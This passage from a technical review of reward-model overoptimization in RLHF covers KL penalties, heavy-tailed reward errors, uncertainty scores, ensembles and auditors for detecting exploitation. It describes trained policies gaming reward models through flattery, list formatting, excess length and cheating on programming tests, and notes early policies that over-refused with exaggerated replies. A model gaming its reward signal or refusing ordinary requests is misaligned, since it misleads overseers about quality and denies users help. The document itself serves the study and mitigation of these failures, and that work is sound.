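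Zhu and colleagues illustrate the reference vector with two responses, (1, 1) and (1, 0), whose comparisons leave the first weight unidentified. Without a reference, the coverage term for the first response is √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)), which grows without limit as λ shrinks, even though the first weight cannot affect the choice between the two. Subtracting the reference (1, 0) from (1, 1) leaves (0, 1), and the term falls to at most 1. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. The average features of the starting policy's responses are another natural choice, because m then measures the average shift that training has to produce.

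### Why optimization selects positive errors

A large variance ratio makes large errors possible, but the extrapolation risk, which is the expected loss of true reward from these errors, also depends on which responses training favors. Training favors responses with a high estimated reward, which is the true reward plus an error, so the responses it selects tend to have positive errors. If the policy instead drifted at random along a poorly identified direction, it would encounter both positive and negative errors, which would roughly cancel.

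Estimation noise alone makes a poorly identified direction look more valuable than it is. Suppose a policy can move one unit either way along the second feature, whose true weight is 1 and whose estimated weight has a standard error of 2. The policy moves in the direction with the higher estimated reward. If the errors are normally distributed, the estimated weight has the wrong sign in 31% of datasets, and the policy then loses 1 unit of true reward. Averaged over datasets, the estimated gain is 1.79 and the true gain is 0.38. For the first feature, which has a true weight of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.02, the estimated and true gains from a one-unit move both average 0.5. If the policy could make only one of these moves, it would choose the second feature in 83% of datasets, even though the average true gain from that move is smaller.

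Training with a KL penalty, the usual method, magnifies such errors exponentially. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. With a penalty of weight λ, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by the exponential of its learned reward divided by λ. The spurious part therefore contributes its own factor, the exponential of its value divided by λ. Overrating a response by 2 units multiplies its relative probability by about 7 when λ is 1, and by about 500 million when λ is 0.1.

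*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) describes an experiment that shows this selection. The researchers split their comparisons into two halves and fitted a separate reward model to each, then trained policies against one model and scored the responses with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first. Sampling error is a likely source of the difference, because both halves came from the same pool and so covered much the same responses. The test would not detect errors that both models share.

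The same project may have run into a shared error. When workers tried to provoke harmful answers, Anthropic had them choose the more harmful of two responses. The data therefore showed what to avoid, but little about what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request might look like. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. A later check of one policy found that its harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data. These results are consistent with poor coverage, but the researchers also note that a plain refusal may really be the least harmful answer, in which case the instructions to the workers were at fault.

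### How true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues gave the first careful measurements of overoptimization. They had a policy with 1.2 billion parameters write pairs of responses, and their stand-in for human labelers compared 100,000 of these pairs. They then tracked true reward as a function of x, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the curves:

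best-of-n sampling: R(x) = x(α − βx)

reinforcement learning: R(x) = x(α − β log x)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly errors offset it. The first curve peaks at x = α/(2β) and the second at x = exp(α/β − 1). The best-of-n formula, chosen from results up to n = 1,000, also held for n up to 60,000. More comparisons raised the true reward and reduced overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL as the smaller one.

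Gao and colleagues relate part of this to a statistical effect. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting for high scores also selects for noise. When the true reward and the noise have equal variance, only half of the estimated gain is real. True reward still rises in this case, so the effect explains why it falls short of the estimate but not why it eventually declines. A decline requires errors that outweigh the real gains as optimization proceeds, and rare features could cause such errors. Suppose one response in 20,000 has a feature that the reward model overrates. The best of 10 responses will almost never have it, but a sample of 60,000 will include at least one that does 95% of the time. The experiment did not test this explanation.

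Researchers have since found the same pattern in other settings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline at high KL in direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It also describes generative reward models that did better on validation tasks when they reasoned before answering, but this advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy was trained against them.

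How the peak depends on the amount of data was unclear until Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward models, the highest true reward rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons (R² = 0.992). The plain logarithm fitted almost equally well (0.990), and the square root of the number much worse (0.803). In their theory, the recommended KL limit grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data raises the limit by only about 0.7. The theory may underestimate the value of data in general, because it treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset. If responses share features, comparisons also give information about new responses, and the error variance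 in each direction where the data varies falls in proportion to 1/n. The experiments also only selected or reweighted responses from the starting model, without training a policy.

### How far a KL penalty protects the policy

A KL penalty is often said to address poor coverage by keeping the policy close to its starting point, where the reward model is reliable. This is exactly right if the starting policy wrote all the compared responses, the labels are near ties, the features of its responses are normally distributed, and training only shifts their average by m. The KL divergence is then mᵀ Σ_data⁻¹ m, and the variance of the error in the estimated gain is 4/n times that. In the two-feature example, a one-unit shift has a KL of 1 along the first feature and 10,000 along the second, so practically any penalty would prevent the second shift. With 10,000 comparisons, the estimated gain from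 a shift fixed in advance with a KL of 25 has a standard error of only 0.1. But training picks its shift after the weights are fitted, so the worst error at this KL is typically √d times larger for d features, or about 0.14 with two features and more than 6 with 4,096.

The protection weakens sharply when a feature is rare instead of normally distributed. Suppose one response in 20,000 flatters the user by one unit and the others don't flatter. The variance of the feature differences is still about 0.0001 and the standard error of the weight is still 2, but only about one of the 10,000 comparisons includes a flattering response. A policy that always flatters has a KL of log 20,000, or 9.9, compared with 10,000 in the normal case. Anthropic's 2022 run used a penalty weight of 0.001 and typically kept the KL below 100, so a shift of this size would have been well within its range.

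*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies errors in automatic checkers, notes that a KL limit keeps exploitation of an error rare if the limit is small and the starting policy rarely exploits the error. If one in 20,000 responses exploits a flaw at the start, a KL of 1 allows at most about 14% of responses to exploit it, while a KL of 9.9 allows all of them to. The KL penalty does not depend on which responses are correct.

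The KL also measures distance from the starting policy, which may not have produced the responses that were compared. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, considered using responses from the 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model to train the 2-billion-parameter version. The average KL between the two was 456.4. They also inferred from a figure in Anthropic's 2022 paper, which plots reward against the square root of the KL, that the trained policy gave its responses, on average, more than exp(25) (about 70 billion) times their starting probability. KL is an average log ratio, so a KL of 25 means the average ratio is at least exp(25).

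Ye and colleagues conclude from these figures that coverage probably breaks down in realistic training, but the figures show only that guarantees based on probability ratios are useless at this scale. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that the model writes one at a time, so raising each token's probability by 5% gives a 500-token response a ratio of about exp(25). The policy might have changed little except its phrasing, and its features might vary about as much as before. The largest probability ratio is only an upper limit on the variance ratio, which can be far smaller and which a developer can check along each direction. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) similarly warns against relying on KL alone, since reward error can grow exponentially between the starting policy and a policy within a fixed KL of it.

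*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an even stronger counterexample, using errors with heavy tails. This means that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Suppose this probability is 1/t². A policy can then raise the share of responses with errors above 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in 1,000 and leave its other responses unchanged. Its average learned reward rises by at least about 10, while the KL is only about 0.01. A higher threshold and a lower share can make the KL smaller still without reducing the gain. True quality hardly changes, because 99.9% of the responses are the same as before. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the same gain by the same method would require a KL of about 50,000.

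Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. They also tested existing reward models for heavy tails. The scores that one open model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed. If the best text found by a targeted search were used in 1% of responses, it would add less than 0.03 to the average reward at a KL of about 13. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. Light tails also rule out only the extreme failure. In the flattery example, the error is bounded for any fitted weight, but a KL of 9.9 is enough to produce all of it.

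*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence instead of KL prevents unbounded reward inflation for a broad class of heavy tails. Rényi divergence can penalize large probability ratios more heavily than KL does.

Experiments also cast doubt on the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. True reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that distance isn't the only factor. It compared ordinary training with a method that periodically resets the penalty's reference to the current policy. In theory, k rounds with resets have the same optimum as a single round with a penalty 1/k as strong. The learned rewards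 were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy can also let the best responses become exponentially less likely during training before it pulls the policy back.

### Which errors lower true reward

Some errors do no harm even when the policy reaches the responses they affect. For a single weight, getting the sign right matters most. If the true weight is 1, an estimate of 3 still moves the policy in the right direction, but too far, at the expense of other directions. An estimate of 0.2 gives up some of the gain, and an estimate of −1 causes training to reduce quality.

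The classification of reward errors by Shang and colleagues as harmful, benign or beneficial rests on a formula for how training changes a policy. In their simplified policy, each response has a score that is linear in its features and that determines its probability. The score of response y grows at the rate

Σ π(y′) A(y′) φ(y′)·φ(y),

where the sum runs over all responses y′, π(y′) is the current probability of y′, and A(y′) is its learned reward minus the policy's current average. An overrated response with an above-average score therefore also pulls up every response with similar features, including those whose own rewards are correct. In a simulation of a helpful error, the best response had a reward of 1, a more probable one had 0.8 and all the rest had −1. The policy first settled on the 0.8 response and stalled there. When the researchers wrongly scored that response at −1, the policy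 moved straight to the best one.

For training with a KL penalty of weight β, one can also say exactly when an error hurts. Let Δ be the error of the learned reward, and imagine increasing it gradually from zero to its full size. At each point, the true reward of the best policy under that penalty changes at the rate

(1/β) · Cov(true reward, Δ),

with the covariance taken over the responses that this policy produces. Errors that overrate the better of these responses raise true reward, and errors that overrate the worse ones lower it. What counts is accuracy among the responses that the policy comes to favor. At β = 0.1, a response with a learned reward 1 unit higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much extra weight, so responses with middling rewards soon stop mattering.

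*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a bound on the loss. The bound multiplies the reward model's average error on its fitting distribution by 1/β and by a coverage factor. This factor depends on how well that distribution covers every policy on the path from the one the true reward would produce to the one the learned reward produces. A small error on the starting policy's responses is therefore not enough to guarantee a small loss. The researchers propose giving high-reward examples exponentially more weight when fitting the reward model. But if an imperfect reward model supplies these weights, the fit can concentrate on a narrow set of responses that this model happens to score highly, which makes the bound worse.

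Higuchi and colleagues assume that reward depends on a single hidden direction and that the learner receives noisy scores instead of comparisons, so their exact rates may not carry over to ordinary reward models. Their analysis still suggests how to choose the penalty β. A smaller β allows more optimization but increases the effect of reward errors, so they first rule out values for which the bound on this effect exceeds a set tolerance. From the remaining values, they choose the one that best balances closeness to the intended β against the other terms in their bound.

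## How to find poorly identified directions in a trained reward model

The most damaging reward errors tend to lie along directions in which the policy's responses vary much more than the training comparisons did. A developer can calculate these directions from the reward model, its training comparisons and some responses from the current policy. Only the last step requires new labels. *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) tested a close variant of this calculation on a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

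### Building the information matrix

The developer first runs the reward model over every training pair, records the features that enter its last layer for each response, and subtracts one response's features from the other's. Refitting the last layer by logistic regression on these differences is worthwhile because the formula for the standard errors assumes that the weights are the best fit to the data, which training for a single pass through the data doesn't guarantee. If the refitted model ranks held-out pairs noticeably worse than the original did, the features probably come from the wrong layer or the wrong position in the text. Earlier layers may retain details that the last one has dropped, but the reward is not a weighted sum of their outputs, so a matrix built from them would describe a different model. Zhang and colleagues used only the last layer and suggest intermediate layers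 as future work.

Third-party reward models often come without their training data, as Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method measures how far the last-layer weights must move to reverse a policy update. It doesn't need the training data, but it treats all directions as equally uncertain.

The next step is to add up p̂(1 − p̂) z zᵀ over the training pairs and add a small number λ, called the ridge, to each diagonal entry. Without a ridge, the matrix has no inverse if any direction is unidentified. Adding the ridge amounts to assuming, before seeing any data, that a typical weight is about 1/√λ in size. In the two-feature example with 10,000 near-tied pairs, the second weight has a standard error of 2 without a ridge. A ridge of 0.01 lowers this to 1.96, and a ridge of 1 lowers it to 0.89. A ridge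 of 100 lowers it to 0.1, which would hide how poorly the data identify that weight.

The developer can reasonably start by scaling all features to a similar spread and choosing λ so that 1/√λ matches the size of the well-identified weights. The developer should then repeat the later steps with λ ten times larger and ten times smaller. If λ is too large, the scores depend on little besides the length of z. If it is too small, the highest scores come from rounding errors in directions the model hardly uses, and the responses that receive them have nothing recognizable in common.

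Zhang and colleagues build their matrix by summing e eᵀ over every response with features e, instead of z zᵀ over every pair, and they leave out the factor p(1 − p). This can make an unidentified direction look well identified. In the earlier example, comparisons between two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0) leave the first weight unidentified. After 10,000 of these comparisons, the single-response matrix gives a new response with features (3, 0) an uncertainty of only about 0.03, because every compared response has a first feature of 1. But the reward gap between (3, 0) and (1, 0) has no finite standard error without a ridge term.

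The eigenvalues of the finished matrix show how many directions the data informs at all. Where an eigenvalue is barely larger than λ, the ridge and not the data determines the uncertainty. To find the directions that matter for the policy, the developer looks for the v that give the largest values of

vᵀ Σ_policy v / vᵀ I v,

where I is the information matrix including the ridge. Standard numerical software finds a full set of such directions, and their values add up to the expected squared error in the reward gap over the policy's pairs. If a few values dominate, there are a few directions to investigate. If Σ_policy comes from too few responses, the top directions fit the peculiarities of individual responses and change when the developer draws a second sample.

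### Scoring the current policy's responses

Each response from the current policy then gets the score

s = √(zᵀ I⁻¹ z),

where z is its features minus those of a reference response to the same prompt. This is the standard error of the predicted reward gap between the two.

Held-out comparisons provide a baseline for the scores. For near ties, their mean squared score is about 4d/n, so a typical score is 0.4 with 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons. If held-out pairs score much higher than training pairs, there is too little data for the number of features. With normally distributed features and a negligible ridge, the mean squared score is n/(n − d − 1) times as high for held-out pairs as for training pairs. This factor is 1.04 for 100,000 comparisons but 1.7 for 10,000. The policy can be summarized by the share of its responses that score above the 99th percentile of held-out pairs, which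 should be about 1% if its responses differ from the reference no more than the paired responses in the data differ from each other.

The starting policy is the natural source of references. Averaging the features of several of its responses to each prompt makes z depend less on which response was sampled. It helps to score the starting policy against its own references before training. If many scores already exceed the held-out range, the comparison data came from models that write differently from it. Using a reference from another prompt is a worse mistake, because z then includes differences between the prompts. A sign of this mistake is that the highest-scoring responses share a topic or a language but no trait that a policy could adopt.

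Responses sampled early in the policy's training may nearly all score within the held-out range, so they are little help in predicting what the policy will later produce. Very late in training, the responses may have degenerated into text that nobody needs a label to reject. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a policy, asked to name a company that gives back to the community, repeated phrases about ensuring "quality and quality". The response scored 7.1 under the learned reward but −0.9 under the larger reward model used as ground truth. Scoring a series of checkpoints and sampling from those where scores begin to leave the held-out range avoids both problems.

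Zhang and colleagues did this every 10 steps of a PPO run. They used a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment and trained a smaller reward model on its choices, 30% of which they had randomly mislabeled. They set the KL penalty to zero to provoke overoptimization. Their uncertainty measure had a correlation of 0.984 with the gap between learned and true reward on Anthropic's dialogue data, and 0.994 on summaries of Reddit posts. But both the uncertainty and the gap rose during training, which alone would produce a high correlation. The result supports using the measure to detect that a run is going wrong, but not necessarily to identify the bad responses within one checkpoint.

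### Reading and labeling the highest-scoring responses

To find out what is unusual about a high-scoring response, the developer can split its squared score into one part per eigenvector v of the information matrix, (v·z)² divided by the eigenvalue, and see which directions contribute most. Sorting the responses by v·z and reading those at both ends often suggests what a direction represents, such as flattery or heavy use of lists. If several eigenvalues are nearly equal, their eigenvectors are arbitrary mixtures of one another, and grouping the high-scoring responses by similarity and reading each group works better. Either way, the interpretation is a guess until the developer tests it, for instance by adding the suspected trait to ordinary responses and checking whether their features move along v.

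The last step is to collect new human comparisons between the policy's responses and their references, and to report the error separately for each score band. The two-feature example shows why. Its true weights are 0.5 and 1, but the fitted weights are 0.52 and −1, so training pushes the policy toward less of the second feature. The table shows responses that match the reference in the first feature and fall below it in the second.

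| Shortfall in the second feature | Score s | Predicted win rate | True win rate | Labels needed for a gap of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 50.2% | 49.8% | About 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 52% | 48% | About 400 |
| 1 | 2 | 73% | 27% | Fewer than 10 |

A handful of labels in the top band is enough to reveal an error that takes tens of thousands of labels to detect on ordinary pairs. Real bands mix many directions, so a few hundred labels per band is safer. With 400 labels, the standard error of a win rate is at most 2.5 percentage points.

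Within each band, the developer should draw pairs at random instead of choosing the most suspicious ones, or the error estimate will be too high. Errors of opposite sign can also cancel, as they do in calibration scores. The developer can reduce this risk by reporting the win rate of the policy's response over the reference separately for each main direction. The results also test the scores, because poor identification alone can't explain reward gaps that are wrong by much more than s.

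### Ensembles, Laplace approximations and second reward models

The most common alternative is an ensemble. Developers train several reward models that differ in their random starting values or data order, and use the spread of their scores as a measure of uncertainty. Each model can add its own constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt, so the spread of raw scores partly reflects these arbitrary constants. Developers can remove them by subtracting each model's score for a common reference before measuring the spread.

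In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models tracked the reward error about as well as the single-model score on dialogue (correlation 0.980) and somewhat less well on summaries (0.909), using about three times the compute. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models did much worse, with correlations of 0.787 on dialogue and −0.594 on summaries. Using five of the smaller models did not fix the problem on summaries, which suggests that the quality of the models matters more than their number.

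Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied ensembles most thoroughly, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models by pretraining five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuning each one five times. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The 3-billion-parameter models for the dialogue task, for example, averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Training a policy against one reward model increased the disagreement. Models that shared pretraining agreed more, including in overrating the same responses, so an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed understates the uncertainty.

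Even the ensembles whose members had different pretraining shared errors. After policy training on the dialogue task, the share of responses in list format rose to roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length on the Reddit task, while on a task that rewarded factual consistency they became shorter and left out numbers. All members scored outputs with these changes higher, so disagreement among them did not reveal the errors.

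Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data. This can happen along an unidentified direction, where weights keep their starting values. If every member's weight there starts close to zero, the weights stay nearly equal even though no member has learned its weight from the data.

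The information matrix might not have revealed the problem with lists either. The dialogue reward models learned from about 22,000 comparisons. If 8% of responses are lists, and whether one response in a pair is a list is independent of whether the other is, about 3,200 pairs compare a list with a non-list. The weight on a single feature marking list format would then have a standard error of only about 0.04. Either the policy's lists differed in some other way from those in the data, or the reward models were wrong in a direction that the data identified well.

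A Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. It treats the uncertainty about the weights as a normal distribution centered on the fitted values, with the inverse of the ridge-regularized information matrix as its covariance. When applied to the last layer using feature differences, it is the same calculation as the score s. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it after training to an output layer of about 512 parameters on a frozen language model, so the matrix is small.

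Yang and colleagues extended the approximation to LoRA weights, a small set of added parameters that developers can train instead of the full network. This also captures some of the uncertainty about the features. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to train a 70-million-parameter one, and drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts for best-of-n selection. The estimated uncertainty grew as selection became stronger, as it should. Subtracting it from the learned reward raised the true reward of the selected responses, and combining it with an ensemble helped further. These results are encouraging, but the reward model was far smaller than those in use today.

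*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles and Laplace approximations. It calls a prediction confident if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap, and counts how often a reward model is confident but wrong. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method of estimating uncertainty. Models already tuned for reward modeling were better starting points than generic pretrained ones. But the comparison covers preference data, not responses from a policy trained against the reward model.

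Some reward models output a range of rewards directly. It matters whether the range reflects disagreement among labelers or a lack of data, because labelers may disagree about a response even when data on similar responses is plentiful. According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), estimates of uncertainty from limited data are usually more reliable on unfamiliar responses than estimates of label noise. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to predict several quantiles of the reward and adjusts the resulting interval by conformal prediction, a method for making intervals contain the right answer a set share of the time. The standard guarantee for such intervals assumes that new data resembles the calibration data, and policy training breaks that assumption.

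Scoring the policy with a second reward model, as Anthropic did in 2022 with the two halves of its data, estimates the error itself, whereas all of these other methods estimate only its likely size. In the two-feature example, the first model predicts an average gain of 1.79 for a policy that follows its fitted second weight, but the true average gain is only 0.38. A second model trained on another 10,000 comparisons of the same kind would estimate a gain of 0.38 on average, because its errors did not influence which way the policy moved. A single estimate would still have a standard error of 2, so the method is better at measuring the overall gap between predicted and true gain than at finding which directions it comes from.

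However, both of Anthropic's models built on the same pretraining data, so Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the test may have understated overoptimization. Their own results support this. They judged trained policies with a larger reward model fitted to the same comparisons, and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not learned from those comparisons. By PaLM 2's ratings, quality fell in more cases as the policy moved further from its starting point. A good second model therefore needs both different pretraining and comparisons from a different source, which is expensive.

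### Detecting exploitation in internal features

Other researchers look for bad responses in the reward model's features without estimating the uncertainty of its weights. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, developed a reward model called InfoRM. It passes its features through a compressed layer, which training pushes to keep what predicts human preferences and drop everything else. In this compressed space they measure how far a response s lies from ordinary ones:

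D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's responses. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to a step in a direction where ordinary responses hardly vary. If those responses are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so one can calculate a p-value for how unusual any response is. Miao and colleagues report the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01.

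Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model lay far from the ordinary ones, while the trained policy's other responses stayed close. The flagged share was low early in training and then rose sharply. Euclidean distance and cosine distance did not separate the groups. The formula resembles the score s, but it measures how unusual a response is for the starting policy rather than how much can be learned about the response from the comparisons. It can therefore be used without the training comparisons, but a response can be ordinary for the starting policy and still depend on a weight that the data did not determine.

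The same researchers found that outliers in the features of a standard reward model were more scattered and did not reliably indicate exploitation, so a developer who applies the distance to an existing reward model can't count on the same results. The evidence for InfoRM also depends on GPT-4 checking for known problems such as excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetition. The experiments don't show whether the distance would flag an unusual response that is better than the ordinary ones, or miss a harmful one that looks normal.

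In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector instead of using a fixed distance. A policy learned to earn high rewards by exploiting a frozen reward model, while a classifier called the auditor learned to recognize the policy's responses from the reward model's last-layer features. They then compared 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with rewards above 0.85.

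| Measure | Mean for genuine responses | Mean for exploitative responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4's judgment of the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor's probability that the response is genuine | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's features can separate the two groups, but its reward cannot, partly because the researchers selected both groups for high rewards. The separation in the features is more informative because it shows that the model represented a difference between the responses. Its last layer gave that difference too little weight or the wrong sign. Better comparisons could correct this kind of error without changing the features.

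There is a complication. The genuine responses came from the preference dataset and the exploitative ones from the trained attacker, so the auditor may partly have learned to tell who wrote a text. The researchers ruled out one shortcut, in which the auditor only checks whether a response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred one does. When they chose test cases that made this cue misleading, the auditor's average AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. (AUC is the probability of ranking a random genuine response above a random exploitative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

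The auditor also needs training examples similar to the exploits it is meant to detect. An auditor trained on flattery detected excessive length, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. The AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 when an auditor trained on either of these was applied to cheating on programming tests, or the reverse. The score s needs no examples of exploitation, so it is more useful for finding new kinds, while an auditor is better suited to recognizing kinds the developer has already found.

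### The difference between uncertainty and error

The score s depends little on whether the reward model is right. Reversing every label in the training data changes the sign of the fitted last-layer weights, so the model prefers whatever people rejected. But p(1 − p) and z stay the same for every pair, so the information matrix and all the scores are also unchanged.

Systematic label bias is a less extreme version of this. In the earlier example, 10,000 comparisons gave the weight on flattery a standard error of 0.45. Suppose labelers are slightly swayed by flattery, and their choices reflect a weight 0.5 higher than careful judgment would. With a million such comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.045, but the error from the bias stays at 0.5. Ensembles and second reward models trained on the same labelers' choices have the same bias. Beigi and colleagues attribute the weak performance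 of a rival method, based on ensemble disagreement, to such shared biases, and they acknowledge that their own method may miss failures caused by flaws in the preference data.

A missing feature is harder to notice. If two responses differ only in a property that the features don't capture, such as a subtle flaw in a proof, then s is zero, its lowest possible value. Reward models with different pretraining may disagree about such a pair, so it is worth including some in an ensemble, but they may all lack the feature.

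The third problem is a wrong model of the labeler. People may enjoy one compliment and dislike five, but a single weight on flattery gives every compliment the same value. If the data contains many responses with zero or one compliment, the weight is well identified and s grows only in proportion to the number of compliments, so s can be small for a response with five even though the predicted reward has the wrong sign. s can also be small when two groups of labelers have opposite tastes and the Bradley-Terry model averages them into one scale that describes neither group.

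Fresh labels can reveal all of these errors, but only if the developer also labels low-scoring responses. Some of the labeling budget should go to policy responses with low scores and large predicted gains, where the reward model is confident and influential. The labels must also be more reliable than those in the training data. Collecting more labels averages out random disagreement among labelers, but the original labelers' biases will reappear if the same people judge the new pairs under the same conditions. Labelers with more time, relevant expertise or a way to check factual claims are less likely to repeat those biases.

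## Why more comparisons of the usual kind can leave the risk unchanged

Collecting more labels lowers the extrapolation risk from a poorly identified direction in a reward model only if the new pairs differ enough along the directions in which the policy moves. Most teams would collect the new labels as they collected the first batch, by drawing prompts from the same pool and having the same model write the responses. This usually lowers the average error, but the new pairs may still differ too little along those directions to lower the risk.

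Extra data does improve the usual scores. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues found that larger and more diverse datasets gave better reward models, though RLHF as a whole brought diminishing returns. According to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), a dataset's composition may matter more than its size. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from the SafeRLHF dataset outperformed 140,000 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

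### Adding data in the two-feature example

The two-feature example began with 10,000 near-tied comparisons, which gave standard errors of 0.02 on the first weight and 2 on the second. The table compares three ways of adding more comparisons. Its last column gives the chance that the fitted second weight has the wrong sign if its true value is 1.

| Added comparisons | Mean squared error on pairs like the original ones | Standard error of the second weight | Chance of the wrong sign |
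|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0008 | 2 | 31% |
| 10,000 that vary only in the first feature | 0.0006 | 2 | 31% |
| 10,000 of the original kind | 0.0004 | 1.4 | 24% |
| 100 near ties, one unit apart in the second feature | 0.0004 | 0.2 | Less than one in a million |

In the second row, the information about the first weight doubles from 2,500 to 5,000, which halves that feature's share of the error from 0.0004 to 0.0002. The second feature's share stays at 0.0004. The average error falls by a quarter, but the risk for a policy that moves along the second feature is unchanged.

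The last two rows have the same average error, so a test on ordinary pairs would not distinguish the two reward models. But each of the 100 chosen pairs provides 0.25 units of information about the second weight, compared with 0.000025 for an ordinary pair. It would take about a million ordinary comparisons to match all 100.

Near ties this far apart in the second feature are harder to find than ordinary ones. With true weights of 0.5 and 1, a response that is one unit ahead on the second feature ties only if it is two units behind on the first. If the two responses are equal on the first feature, the better one wins 73% of the time and the standard error is 0.22. If the true second weight is 2, the better one wins 88% of the time, each label carries only 0.105 units of information, and the standard error is about 0.31. Even then, the 100 labels are as informative as about 420,000 ordinary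 ones.

### A wrong label that later data cannot correct

In this example, ordinary data slowly improves the estimate of the second weight. Zhu and colleagues describe a worse case, a four-response problem in which almost all the added data carries no information about the weight that matters. They use it to show that a greedy policy can keep losing true reward. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and only one is between responses 2 and 3. The last two columns show the fitted scores when n is large.

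| Response | Features | True reward | Score if the single label is right | Score if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | −1.36 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | −1.46 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so repeated comparisons of them bring the learned second weight closer to 0.1. These comparisons give no information about the first weight, which depends only on the single comparison of responses 2 and 3. Response 2 is worse than response 3 by 1 unit, so the labeler prefers it with probability σ(−1), or about 0.27.

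If that happens, raising the first weight always makes the label more probable, so fitting raises it as far as the constraints allow. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero and the weight vector to have a length of at most 2, which stops the first weight at about 1.36, although its true value is −1. The policy then picks response 1 instead of response 4 and loses 1 unit of true reward.

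For large n, the expected loss is therefore about 0.27. (The published bound of 0.1 is lower because its proof includes only half of the cases with a wrong label.) The loss is practically the same for a thousand comparisons as for a billion. But ten more comparisons of responses 2 and 3 would cut the chance of a wrong first weight from 27% to about 5%.

The data clearly shows that response 4, the best response, is better than response 3, because the two differ only in the second feature. The policy goes wrong because responses 1 and 2 have even higher estimated rewards, which a pessimistic method would lower.

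### A prompt that random sampling misses

Comparisons can also miss a direction because of how a developer samples prompts. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, construct a case with N prompts and two responses to each, the first of which is always better. The feature difference between the responses is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), where α sets the scale of the rewards, so the better response's reward is higher by α/2 on every prompt.

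Suppose the developer draws T prompts uniformly at random.

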